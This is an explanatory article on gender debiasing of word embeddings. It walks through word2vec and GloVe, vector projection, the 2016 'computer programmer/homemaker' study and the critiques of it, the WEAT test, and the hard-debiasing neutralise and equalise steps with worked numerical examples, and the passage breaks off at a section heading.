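# Gender Debiasing of Word Embeddings and Its Limits

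## What is a word embedding, and what does it mean to project out a direction?

Gender debiasing of word embeddings is a family of techniques for removing gender stereotypes from the numerical representations of words that language software uses. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, or list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, by tracking which words occur near each other. People's writing contains stereotypes, and some of them end up in the vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, documented this in a widely used embedding and proposed a geometric remedy, which is to find the direction along which pairs such as "she" and "he" mainly differ and remove it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral. The remedy's appeal and its weaknesses both result from how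 the vectors are learned.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word, but finds it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", which also appear near "spinach" and "chard", will guess that it is a leafy green.

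The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. For each word, a program records how often every other word occurs within, say, four words of it. These are a few of the counts that the textbook gives for Wikipedia:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is already a vector, but it has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero. Shorter vectors, with 50 to 1,000 numbers and few zeros, work better in practice, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

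Google's word2vec program made short vectors popular. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, which reduced the computation needed to train skip-gram.

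1. Every word starts with two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as the word in the middle (w) and one for its role as a neighbour (c).
2. The program moves through the corpus. At "apricot" it finds "jam" close by, so "apricot" and "jam" form a true pair.
3. It also draws a few words at random, such as "Tolstoy" or "matrix", and pairs them with "apricot" as false neighbours. Two to five of these are enough for a large corpus.
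4. For each pair it multiplies the two vectors together entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum is the inner product, written c·w. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 that the pair is a true one.
5. It nudges the vectors so that the true pair scores higher and the false pairs lower.

For a true neighbour c and false neighbours n₁, n₂ and so on, the nudge to the middle word's vector is

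new w = w + η [ (1 − σ(c·w)) c − σ(n₁·w) n₁ − σ(n₂·w) n₂ − … ]

where η is a small step size. The vector moves towards c and away from each n, and it moves furthest where the guess was worst. After many passes nobody needs the guesses any more. The vectors are the product.

The update also brings the vectors of words used in similar ways close together. "Ongchoi" and "spinach" may never share a sentence, but training moves both towards the vectors for "garlic" and "rice", so they finish near each other. The textbook's term for two words having similar neighbours in text is second-order co-occurrence.

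Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex when it is the less expected one. Counting only these pairs would therefore associate "nurse" with men. In the embedding, however, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", because its vector reflects all the other contexts in which it occurs. Deleting a few phrases from the corpus would therefore not remove its association with "female".

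GloVe (Global Vectors), from 2014, is the other static embedding common in this research. It starts from co-occurrence counts over the whole corpus, then fits vectors to ratios of co-occurrence probabilities, because a ratio is more informative than a raw count. "Beard" should occur more often near "man" than near "woman", so its ratio for that pair should be well above 1, while the ratio for "water" should be close to 1. GloVe is more similar to word2vec than it looks, since word2vec's training also implicitly fits a function of the co-occurrence counts.

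The main embedding in the 2016 work is a word2vec table that Google built from news articles. It contains 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases.

### Length, inner product, cosine and projection

Everything debiasing does to these vectors can be worked out on paper in two dimensions. We can draw the vectors v = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4) as arrows from the origin.

By the Pythagorean theorem, the length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the length of v is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and points in the same direction. The unit vector for w is (0.6, 0.8).

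The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: v·w = 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. It is large when two vectors have large entries in the same places, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. It is a flawed measure of similarity because long vectors get high scores with nearly everything, and in tables of counts, frequent words have long vectors.

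Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by both lengths, which gives 10 / (2.24 × 5) ≈ 0.89. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. On the Wikipedia counts above, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Bolukbasi and colleagues first scale every word vector to length 1, so in their work the inner product equals the cosine.

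Projection answers a different question: how much of one vector lies along a given direction? Let the direction be the unit vector g = (0.6, 0.8). The inner product v·g = 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2 is the distance that v reaches along g. The part of v that lies along g is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). To project g out of v is to subtract that part:

v − (v·g) g = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

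What remains is at right angles to g, since 0.8×0.6 − 0.6×0.8 = 0.

Suppose g is the direction from "he" to "she". If a word's vector is at right angles to g, it has the same inner product with "she" as with "he", so by this measure the word is equally similar to both. Debiasing is meant to achieve this for words like "nurse".

Projecting out g also makes two word vectors identical if they differed only along g. For example, the vector u = (0.2, −1.4) has a component of −1 along g, and projecting g out of it gives (0.2, −1.4) + (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), the same result as for v. Words that also differ in other directions keep those differences. In two dimensions, only one dimension remains for them, but in a 300-dimensional embedding, 299 remain, all unchanged by the projection.

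### The arithmetic of "man is to king as woman is to queen"

Differences between vectors can carry meaning too. If the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", then the four vectors approximately form a parallelogram, and king − man + woman should land near "queen".

Some made-up coordinates show how the calculation goes, and where it can mislead. Let man = (3, 2), woman = (3, 3), king = (8, 2) and queen = (8, 4.2). Then

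king − man + woman = (8 − 3 + 3, 2 − 2 + 3) = (8, 3)

The program now looks for the word nearest to (8, 3). "King" is 1 unit away and "queen" is 1.2 units away, and "king" also has a slightly higher cosine similarity. To get "queen", the program has to exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers, as Mikolov and colleagues did from the start. The numbers here are invented, but Jurafsky and Martin note that in real word2vec and GloVe spaces, too, the nearest vector is usually one of the input words or a close variant. For example, the unrestricted method completes "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potato" or "potatoes" instead of "brown".

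With that rule, the arithmetic works fairly often. The first word2vec paper tested it on 8,869 questions about meaning, including family pairs such as brother and sister, and 10,675 about grammar. In one comparison, the skip-gram vectors gave exactly the right word for 55 percent of the meaning questions and 59 percent of the grammar questions. Results are best for frequent words and for certain relations, such as countries and their capitals.

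For years it was unclear why analogy arithmetic works at all. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. In its model, every word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute independently affects which words appear near the word. Independent effects multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Vectors that fit the logarithm of the co-occurrence statistics, as GloVe's do, therefore shift by the same amount whenever "masculine" changes to "feminine", whatever the word's other attributes, so the parallelogram is exact in this idealised model.

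Real language is messier, but the model accounts for an odd earlier finding. Analogy arithmetic still worked after researchers removed from the corpus the word pairs that exemplify a relation, such as man–woman and king–queen. The regularity evidently does not depend on those pairs, which suggests that the gender pattern is spread over the statistics of a great many words.

### Static vectors, contextual vectors and embedding layers

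Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. "Mouse" has a single vector for both the rodent and the computer device. Later models such as BERT compute contextual vectors, so the vector for "mouse" differs between a sentence about cheese and one about screens.

Contextual models still begin with a table of vectors, called the embedding layer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes current language models as first looking up a vector for each piece of the input, then combining those vectors in later layers into representations of meaning in context. Each entry in the table usually stands for a token, which may be a whole word or a fragment. In the textbook's example, a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens, so a single word can take up several rows of the table.

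Unlike a finished word2vec file, an embedding layer can change during training. Each time the network makes a poor prediction, the training procedure adjusts its weights, including the embeddings. An engineer can fill the layer with random numbers at first or copy in ready-made vectors, then either freeze them or let training keep changing them. If the copied vectors have been debiased but the layer is not frozen, training can restore the removed property wherever it helps with the task.

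### Linear and non-linear classifiers

Researchers often test whether vectors still contain gender information by training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to predict a word's gender association from its vector alone.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the "bias", which here has nothing to do with prejudice. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), constant 0.5 and input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1). The sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.70, a yes if the cut-off is one half.

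The boundary between yes and no is the set of inputs for which the weighted sum is zero. This is a straight line when each input has two numbers, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line, when each has 300. The weighted sum is an inner product, so a linear classifier ranks words by how far their vectors extend in the direction of its weights. Projecting out that direction gives every word the same score, so the classifier can no longer distinguish between them. A linear classifier whose weights point in a different direction may still succeed.

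Some patterns have no flat boundary. The textbook example is "one or the other but not both", which Yang (2025) uses in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* to explain the limits of the simplest neural unit. If class A contains the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), no straight line has both A points on one side and both B points on the other. The two classes also have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so they can't be distinguished by comparing averages.

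A non-linear classifier can easily separate the classes by computing intermediate values. It first adds the two numbers to get s, then computes t = s − 1, replacing t with 0 if it is negative. The score s − 2t is 0 for both points in class A and 1 for both in class B. Replacing negative values with 0 is the non-linear step, and without it the score would be just another weighted sum.

If a linear classifier can't tell stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones, that is evidence that no single direction separates them. A non-linear classifier may still be able to tell them apart, and most programs that use word vectors are neural networks, which are non-linear.

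## What did the 2016 study find, and does its famous analogy hold up?

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to show that the Google News embedding contained gender stereotypes before removing anything from it. They measured where occupation words lie between "he" and "she" and used the vectors to generate analogies. The analogies made the study famous, but they are weaker evidence than the occupation measurements.

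### Occupations between "he" and "she"

The researchers took the 50,000 most frequent entries in the embedding and kept only those in lower-case letters with fewer than 20 characters, which left 26,377 words and short phrases. Then they projected the occupation words onto the direction from "he" to "she", leaving out words like "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. The occupations furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect.

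To find out whether people share these associations, the researchers hired US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Ten workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the projections was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. The embedding matches popular stereotypes only loosely. For example, it ranks "protege" among the most masculine occupations, which few people would do.

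When the researchers repeated the projection with GloVe vectors trained on web pages, the new ranking correlated with the word2vec ranking at 0.81. This was a closer match than the one between the word2vec ranking and the raters' judgments. Since both the algorithm and the corpus were different, the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of word2vec or of news writing.

The effect is small in absolute terms. The researchers built a gender direction from ten word pairs, instead of only "she" and "he", and measured its cosine with 327 occupations. Ignoring sign, the average was 0.08, while random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The evidence for stereotyping therefore comes more from which occupations lean female or male than from how far they lean.

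In another experiment, the workers themselves listed words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" or "football". For each list, the researchers kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. They then applied a rule that labels a word female if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he". Its labels matched the workers' on 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotyped ones. These were the clearest cases, which is presumably why the agreement is so much better than for occupations in general. But closeness to "she" doesn't distinguish "waitress" from "sewing", so debiasing that keeps the first association and deletes the second needs some other way to tell them apart.

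Stereotypes also affect how neutral words relate to one another, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. "Softball" and "football" are both neutral by definition. Yet the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line between them were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. To estimate how much gender contributes to such a similarity, the researchers removed the gender direction from both vectors, rescaled them to length 1 and measured the similarity again:

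gender share = (similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before

If a similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.10, for example, the share would be 67 percent. They report that share for "receptionist" and "softball", and −1 percent for "pitcher" and "softball". They concede that they have no ground truth for checking these estimates.

### How the study generated its analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing occupations in advance, so instead of supplying three words of each analogy, they gave their program only "she" and "he" and had it score all pairs of words x and y:

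S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The score is high when the step from y to x points in nearly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". The expression ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two words, and for vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Limiting the distance to 1 keeps the two words related in meaning. Without this limit, the best female partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is so feminine.

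The researchers took the 150 highest-scoring pairs, allowing each word x only once. Ten workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The researchers counted 72 pairs as appropriate, including queen–king, waitress–waiter and convent–monastery, and 29 as stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry, nurse–surgeon and cupcakes–pizzas. About 50 others, such as pink–red and wonderful–great, fit neither category.

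These counts are less reliable than they look. The stated cut-off for a stereotyped pair is five of the ten raters, but applying it to the ratings in the study's appendix gives 38 pairs. A count of 29 requires a cut-off of six. The raters' instructions also gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype. That may have raised the scores of pairs like nurse–surgeon and registered nurse–physician, which nine of the ten raters called stereotyped.

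### The "computer programmer" example

The 150 pairs could not have included "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", because the pair generator used only the 50,000 most frequent entries in the embedding and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the title example came from the standard analogy arithmetic, which is barred from returning input words. When students at Carleton College reran the pair generator, it matched "homemaker" with "schoolteacher", a pair that ranked only 774th (Ellis, Polanco and colleagues, *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers'*).

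The ban on input words is harmless for "man is to king as woman is to queen", where all four words should differ. For occupations it is not, because it makes "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" impossible. Nissim and colleagues removed the ban and asked three well-known questions again, using the same Google News vectors:

| Question | Input words banned | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
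| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not returning "doctor" when the program blocks that answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues mentioned this restriction in an appendix, but Nissim and colleagues believe that many researchers didn't know about it and that people outside the field were even less likely to know.

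However, the right-hand column doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. On Mikolov and colleagues' general analogy test, allowing input words as answers reduced accuracy from 71 to 21 percent, mostly because the program repeated the second word of the question. A procedure that can't produce "queen" from "king" would probably answer "doctor" even if the embedding were heavily stereotyped.

The famous analogy is weak evidence, though perhaps not worthless. "Homemaker" was closer to the computed point than any other permitted word, including every other computing job, which is at least odd. But the answer alone doesn't show how much of this comes from the step from "man" to "woman" and how much from the words that were already near "computer programmer".

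The choice of query words also matters. The answer for "doctor" is "gynecologist" with "man" and "woman", but "nurse" with "he" and "she". "Gynecologist" may have more to do with the sex of the patients than with that of the doctor, since "obstetrician" and "midwife" also rank high. Researchers also tend to ask for the female counterpart of a male doctor and seldom the reverse, which is a different calculation and can give a different answer. The unbiased answer is not always clear either. "He is to actor as she is to …" is obviously completed by "actress", but "doctor" has no female form, so the most natural neutral answer is "doctor" itself, which the program excludes.

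Selective reporting makes this worse. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 study in which Thomas Manzini and colleagues used analogies to look for racial stereotypes. In the first version, Manzini's team accidentally asked the reverse of the intended question, yet still found answers that seemed to confirm the expected prejudice. When Nissim's team tried to reproduce one of the answers reported in a later version, it ranked 7,172nd on average.

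### Which objections apply to the pair generator?

The objection about query words is much weaker for the 2016 pair generator, because its only inputs were "she" and "he". Nissim and colleagues agree that this leaves far less room for the researcher's expectations to influence the results.

The ban on repeated words affects the pair generator differently. The generator can't produce "doctor–doctor" either, because subtracting a vector from itself leaves zero, and the program gives such a pair a score of 0. But it searched the whole vocabulary for two different words separated along the gender direction, not for the female counterpart of "doctor", and nothing in the formula forces "nurse" and "surgeon" to be such a pair. If occupations had no gender associations in the embedding, the top 150 would presumably contain more pairs like pink–red, and raters would find few stereotypes. The count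 can go down, since the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19 to 6 percent after debiasing. The 29 pairs are therefore better evidence than the example in the title.

The program returns 150 pairs even if the later ones are poor. In the replication by Ellis and colleagues, her–his scored 0.68, while registered nurse–physician scored 0.32 and sewing–carpentry 0.30. The stereotyped pairs therefore fit the gender direction much less closely than the pronouns did.

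The generator's settings are also open to challenge. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the distance limit of 1 because it often worked well in practice, and they gave no reason for stopping at 50,000 words. Nissim and colleagues fixed one of the two words as "doctor", used "man" and "woman" as the starting pair, and varied both settings. These are some of the partners that the formula found for "doctor":

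| Most frequent words searched | Distance limit 0.8 | Distance limit 1.0 | Distance limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |

The same vectors produce both "nurse", which looks like a stereotype, and "doctors", which doesn't. The table covers only one question, so it doesn't show how much the total of 29 would change, but it does make that number hard to treat as a property of the embedding alone. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

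### A test without analogies

Psychologists had already faced a similar problem with people, who may not admit to a stereotype or even be aware of it. The Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. If someone sorts faster when female names share a category with family words than with career words, psychologists infer that the person associates female names more strongly with family. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the test to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. They called their version the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT.

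The test needs four lists of words. In the career test, X is a list of eight male names, such as John and Paul, and Y is a list of eight female names, such as Amy and Joan. A contains career words, such as "salary" and "office", and B contains family words, such as "home" and "wedding". The calculation starts with an association score for each name w:

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

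A positive score means that the name is closer to career words, and a negative one that it is closer to family words. The effect size then compares the two groups of names:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

Suppose John scores 0.08, Paul 0.04, Amy −0.12 and Joan −0.08. The group averages are 0.06 and −0.10, which differ by 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.082, so d is about 1.94, close to the maximum of 2.

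To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers use a permutation test. They divide the same names into two equal groups in other ways and recalculate the difference. Sixteen names allow 12,870 such divisions. The p-value is the proportion of divisions that give a larger difference than the real one, so a small p-value means that the difference between male and female names is unusually large.

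Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The three gender tests all showed the expected stereotype:

| Association tested | Effect size d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| Maths with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 |

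This avoids the main faults of the analogies. No answer is forbidden, and an embedding without the stereotype could score zero or below. The researchers also took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they couldn't pick words that happened to give a striking result. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), reports rerunning every test on word2vec vectors from Google News. The effects were again large and statistically significant. These results are better evidence of stereotypes in this kind of embedding than the "homemaker" analogy.

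The effect size is easy to misread, though. If all four scores in the invented example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.94, because the standard deviation would also shrink. A high d therefore means that the two groups barely overlap, even if every association is weak. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against comparing their figures directly with those from people, because the "subjects" of their test are words. According to *ML-EAT* (2024), WEAT has become one of the most widely used measures of bias in computational social science, and researchers have since applied it to debiased vectors. But *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

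### Stereotypes, facts and an earlier attempt at removal

Caliskan and colleagues also calculated, for 50 occupations, how much closer each word's vector was to female terms than to male ones. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The association of "nurse" with women is therefore partly a stereotype and partly accurate information about who works as a nurse, and the vectors don't separate the two.

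Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that the associations might be useful statistics for some purposes, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality and using debiased vectors wherever possible. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were more doubtful about removing the associations, because they believed prejudice and ordinary meaning come from the same regularities in language. They concluded that no algorithm alone can eliminate prejudice, and that people have to compensate for it with knowledge of the society concerned.

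Schmidt (2015) had already tried removing gender from word embeddings in an October blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary*. He trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors, then projected two directions out of every word's vector, one from "he" to "she" and one from "man" to "woman". This moved "guy" from the 1,826th closest word to "she" to about the sixth. He then looked for masculine and feminine words that had become each other's nearest match. Many were ordinary counterparts such as "uncle" and "aunt", but the list also paired "surgeon" with "nurse" and "genius" with "goddess".

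Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Schmidt with finding the bias independently and proposing a similar but simpler remedy. Schmidt asked what language would look like without gender, so he removed it even from "he" and "she", and "he" became the closest word to "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the association with women from "nurse" but keep it in "queen".

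## How does hard debiasing work, step by step?

To take gender out of "nurse" but not out of "queen", Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction only from neutral words and treated gendered pairs separately. Their method, hard debiasing, has four steps:

1. Find the gender direction, g, from ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he".
2. List the gender-specific words, and count all other words as neutral.
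3. Neutralise: remove g from every neutral word.
4. Equalise: make pairs such as "she" and "he" mirror images of each other.

The researchers argue for debiasing because biased vectors can affect the programs that use them. They imagine someone searching for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory held 127 student pages that differed only in the names. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, so a search engine that relies on it might rank John's page above Mary's. One could object that the embedding only reflects society, and that society should change instead. The researchers reply that software should at least not amplify the bias, and that debiased vectors may even reduce it slightly. However, the search engine is hypothetical, and they didn't test any program built on the vectors.

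### Finding the gender direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender. "Man" can also be an exclamation, or a verb as in "man the station", so the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" reflects more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs. Three consist of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son) and one of first names (Mary–John). The other four are female–male, woman–man, girl–boy and gal–guy. When the researchers used each pair to sort words that are gendered by definition, they classified 93 percent correctly with "herself" and "himself", but only 75 percent with "Mary" and "John".

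For each pair, the algorithm finds the midpoint of the two vectors and subtracts it from both. Suppose she = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and he = (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Their midpoint is (0.1, 0.62, 0.24). Subtracting it leaves (0.7, −0.02, −0.24) for "she" and the negative of that vector for "he". This step, called centring, removes what the two words have in common, such as being pronouns, and leaves each word with half of the difference between them.

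The centred vectors from ten pairs don't all lie on one line, so the algorithm looks for the line that fits them best. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the differences between the two words in each pair, then g is the vector of length 1 for which this sum is largest:

(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)²

Statisticians call this line the first principal component, and the general procedure principal component analysis (PCA). Vargas and Cotterell (2020) proved in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* that the 2016 formulas amount to PCA on the centred vectors.

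The original description is slightly misleading. It says that the researchers computed the principal components of the ten differences, but the developers of Responsibly, an open-source library that reimplements the method, noticed that the released code centres each pair instead. This matters because standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs, which would remove the shared direction if all ten differences were identical.

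In the Google News embedding, g accounts for most of the variation among the ten pairs, far more than the top component of ten random vectors would, but the rest is not negligible. In their own analysis in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) put the first component's share at about 48 percent and the first five components' combined share at nearly 80 percent.

### Deciding which words keep their gender

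Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific words instead of the neutral ones because there are far fewer to list. They searched the 26,377 words and phrases in their filtered vocabulary for ones whose definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, contain a term such as "female", "man" or "sister". Then they removed by hand any that were not clearly gendered, such as "mating", whose definition mentions a female. This left 218 words.

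The researchers counted doubtful words as neutral because they had web search in mind. They treated "vest" as neutral even though WordNet defines it as a men's undergarment, and they left "rabbi" off the list of gender-specific words because some Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis. The list does include "beard" and "estrogen", although the researchers mention bearded women and the estrogen in men's bodies as exceptions. It also includes "lion", "diva", "maid" and "ballerina". The researchers acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

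The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish the 218 gender-specific words from the rest of the filtered vocabulary, then applied it to all 3 million entries in the embedding, which expanded the list to 6,449. The classifier labels over 99 percent of words correctly, but so would a program that called every word neutral, because only 218 of the 26,377 words in the filtered vocabulary are gender-specific. Its F-score, a stricter measure that accounts for both missed words and false alarms, was 0.63 out of 1.

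If the classifier misses a gender-specific word, the next step removes the gender from that word's vector, and if it wrongly marks a neutral word as gender-specific, any stereotype in that word's vector stays. The list that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code has 1,441 words, so the set of words the code treats as neutral differs from the one in the paper.

### Neutralising and equalising

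Neutralising a word means projecting out g and then rescaling the vector to length 1:

new w = (w − (w·g) g) / ‖w − (w·g) g‖

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), with positive numbers on the female side, and the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1, 0).

With the vectors for "she" and "he" from the example above, "nurse" originally has a similarity of 0.96 to "she" and 0.152 to "he". After neutralising, the similarities are 0.60 and 0.64. "Nurse" is now slightly closer to "he" because "she" and "he" also differ in their second and third coordinates, which neutralising "nurse" doesn't affect.

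Equalising removes those remaining differences:

1. Take the average of the two words: μ = (0.1, 0.62, 0.24).
2. Remove g from the average: ν = (0, 0.62, 0.24). Both words now get this as their neutral part.
3. Add equal and opposite amounts of g, just enough to give each vector length 1:

new she = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g
new he = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Here ‖ν‖² = 0.62² + 0.24² = 0.442, and √(1 − 0.442) ≈ 0.747. The new vectors are she = (0.747, 0.62, 0.24) and he = (−0.747, 0.62, 0.24).

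| Similarity of "nurse" to | Original | After neutralising | After equalising too |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| he | 0.152 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The same equality holds for every neutral word. After equalising, "she" and "he" differ only along g, and a neutralised word w has no component along g. Therefore

w·she − w·he = w·(she − he) = 2 × 0.747 × (w·g) = 0

Because all the vectors have length 1, equal similarity also means equal distance. Neutral words can still differ in how close they are to the pair. For instance, a word at (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.564 to both "she" and "he". The algorithm guarantees only that a neutral word is equally distant from the two words in each pair it equalises. This guarantee doesn't cover the distances among neutral words.

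Measuring from the midpoint is important in equalising too. In the Google News embedding, both "male" and "female" lie on the female side of g. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases like "male nurse" may contribute to this. If the algorithm simply rescaled each word's component along g, the two words would end up with identical vectors. Measuring from their midpoint prevents this by placing them on opposite sides.

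Equalising can discard useful distinctions between words, as the researchers concede. In the worked example, "he" started with 0.48 on the third axis and "she" with 0, and both finished with 0.24, so the embedding no longer distinguishes them by whatever that axis represented. The researchers' own example is the verb in "to grandfather a regulation", which has no counterpart with "grandmother". A language model should assign a higher probability to the phrase with "grandfather", but equalising removes the distinction.

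The researchers do want to remove some differences of this kind. For example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by a wider margin than for other gendered pairs, which they regard as a bias specific to "grandmother". The algorithm cannot distinguish this difference from the one about regulations, so it removes both.

### The soft variant

For applications where this loss matters, Bolukbasi and colleagues also propose soft debiasing. It applies a single linear transformation to all the vectors and then rescales them to length 1. The transformation should preserve the similarities between words while reducing the overlap between neutral words and g. The algorithm chooses it by minimising

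(squared changes in the inner products between all words) + λ × (squared overlaps of neutral words with g)

The number λ sets the trade-off. A small value favours preserving the original embedding, while a very large one, according to the researchers, has the same effect on neutral words as hard debiasing. They used 0.2 in their experiments.

The three words in the worked example give a rough idea of what λ does if the transformation can only shrink the first axis. With λ = 0.2, the best transformation reduces the first coordinate of "nurse" from 0.60 to 0.59 before rescaling. With λ = 10, the coordinate falls to 0.35, and with λ = 100, it falls to 0.13.

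In a real vocabulary, a value of 0.2 probably has an even milder effect. The part of the formula that preserves the embedding adds up changes over hundreds of millions of word pairs, while the part that penalises gender has only one entry per neutral word. This may be why soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing in the 2016 experiments. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) adapts the idea of adjustable strength to hard debiasing, letting the user set the strength separately for each group of words.

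### Measuring direct and indirect bias

Direct bias is the association between a neutral word and gender itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues measure it as the average overlap between a set of neutral words and g, ignoring sign:

direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over the neutral words w

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, a word with a cosine of 0.6 contributes 0.6. With c = 0, every word with a nonzero cosine contributes 1, which may suit applications where even a slight preference is unacceptable. The average of 0.08 for 327 occupations uses c = 1.

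Indirect bias is the gender share from the "softball" example, the fraction of two words' similarity that is lost when g is removed from both. Let nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as before, and receptionist = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.36, all of it from the first axis, g. Without that axis they are at right angles and their similarity is 0, so the indirect bias is (0.36 − 0) / 0.36 = 1, or 100 percent. In the real embedding, it is 67 percent for "receptionist" and "softball", 35 percent for "waitress" and "softball", and 31 percent for "businessman" and "football".

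Direct and indirect bias detect only gender information that lies along g, so neither measures whether debiasing worked more broadly. Neutralised words have no overlap with g, so their direct bias is zero by construction. In Responsibly's reimplementation, it falls from 0.073 to about two billionths, which is rounding error. The indirect bias between two neutralised words is also zero, because removing g a second time changes nothing.

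### What changed in the Google News embedding?

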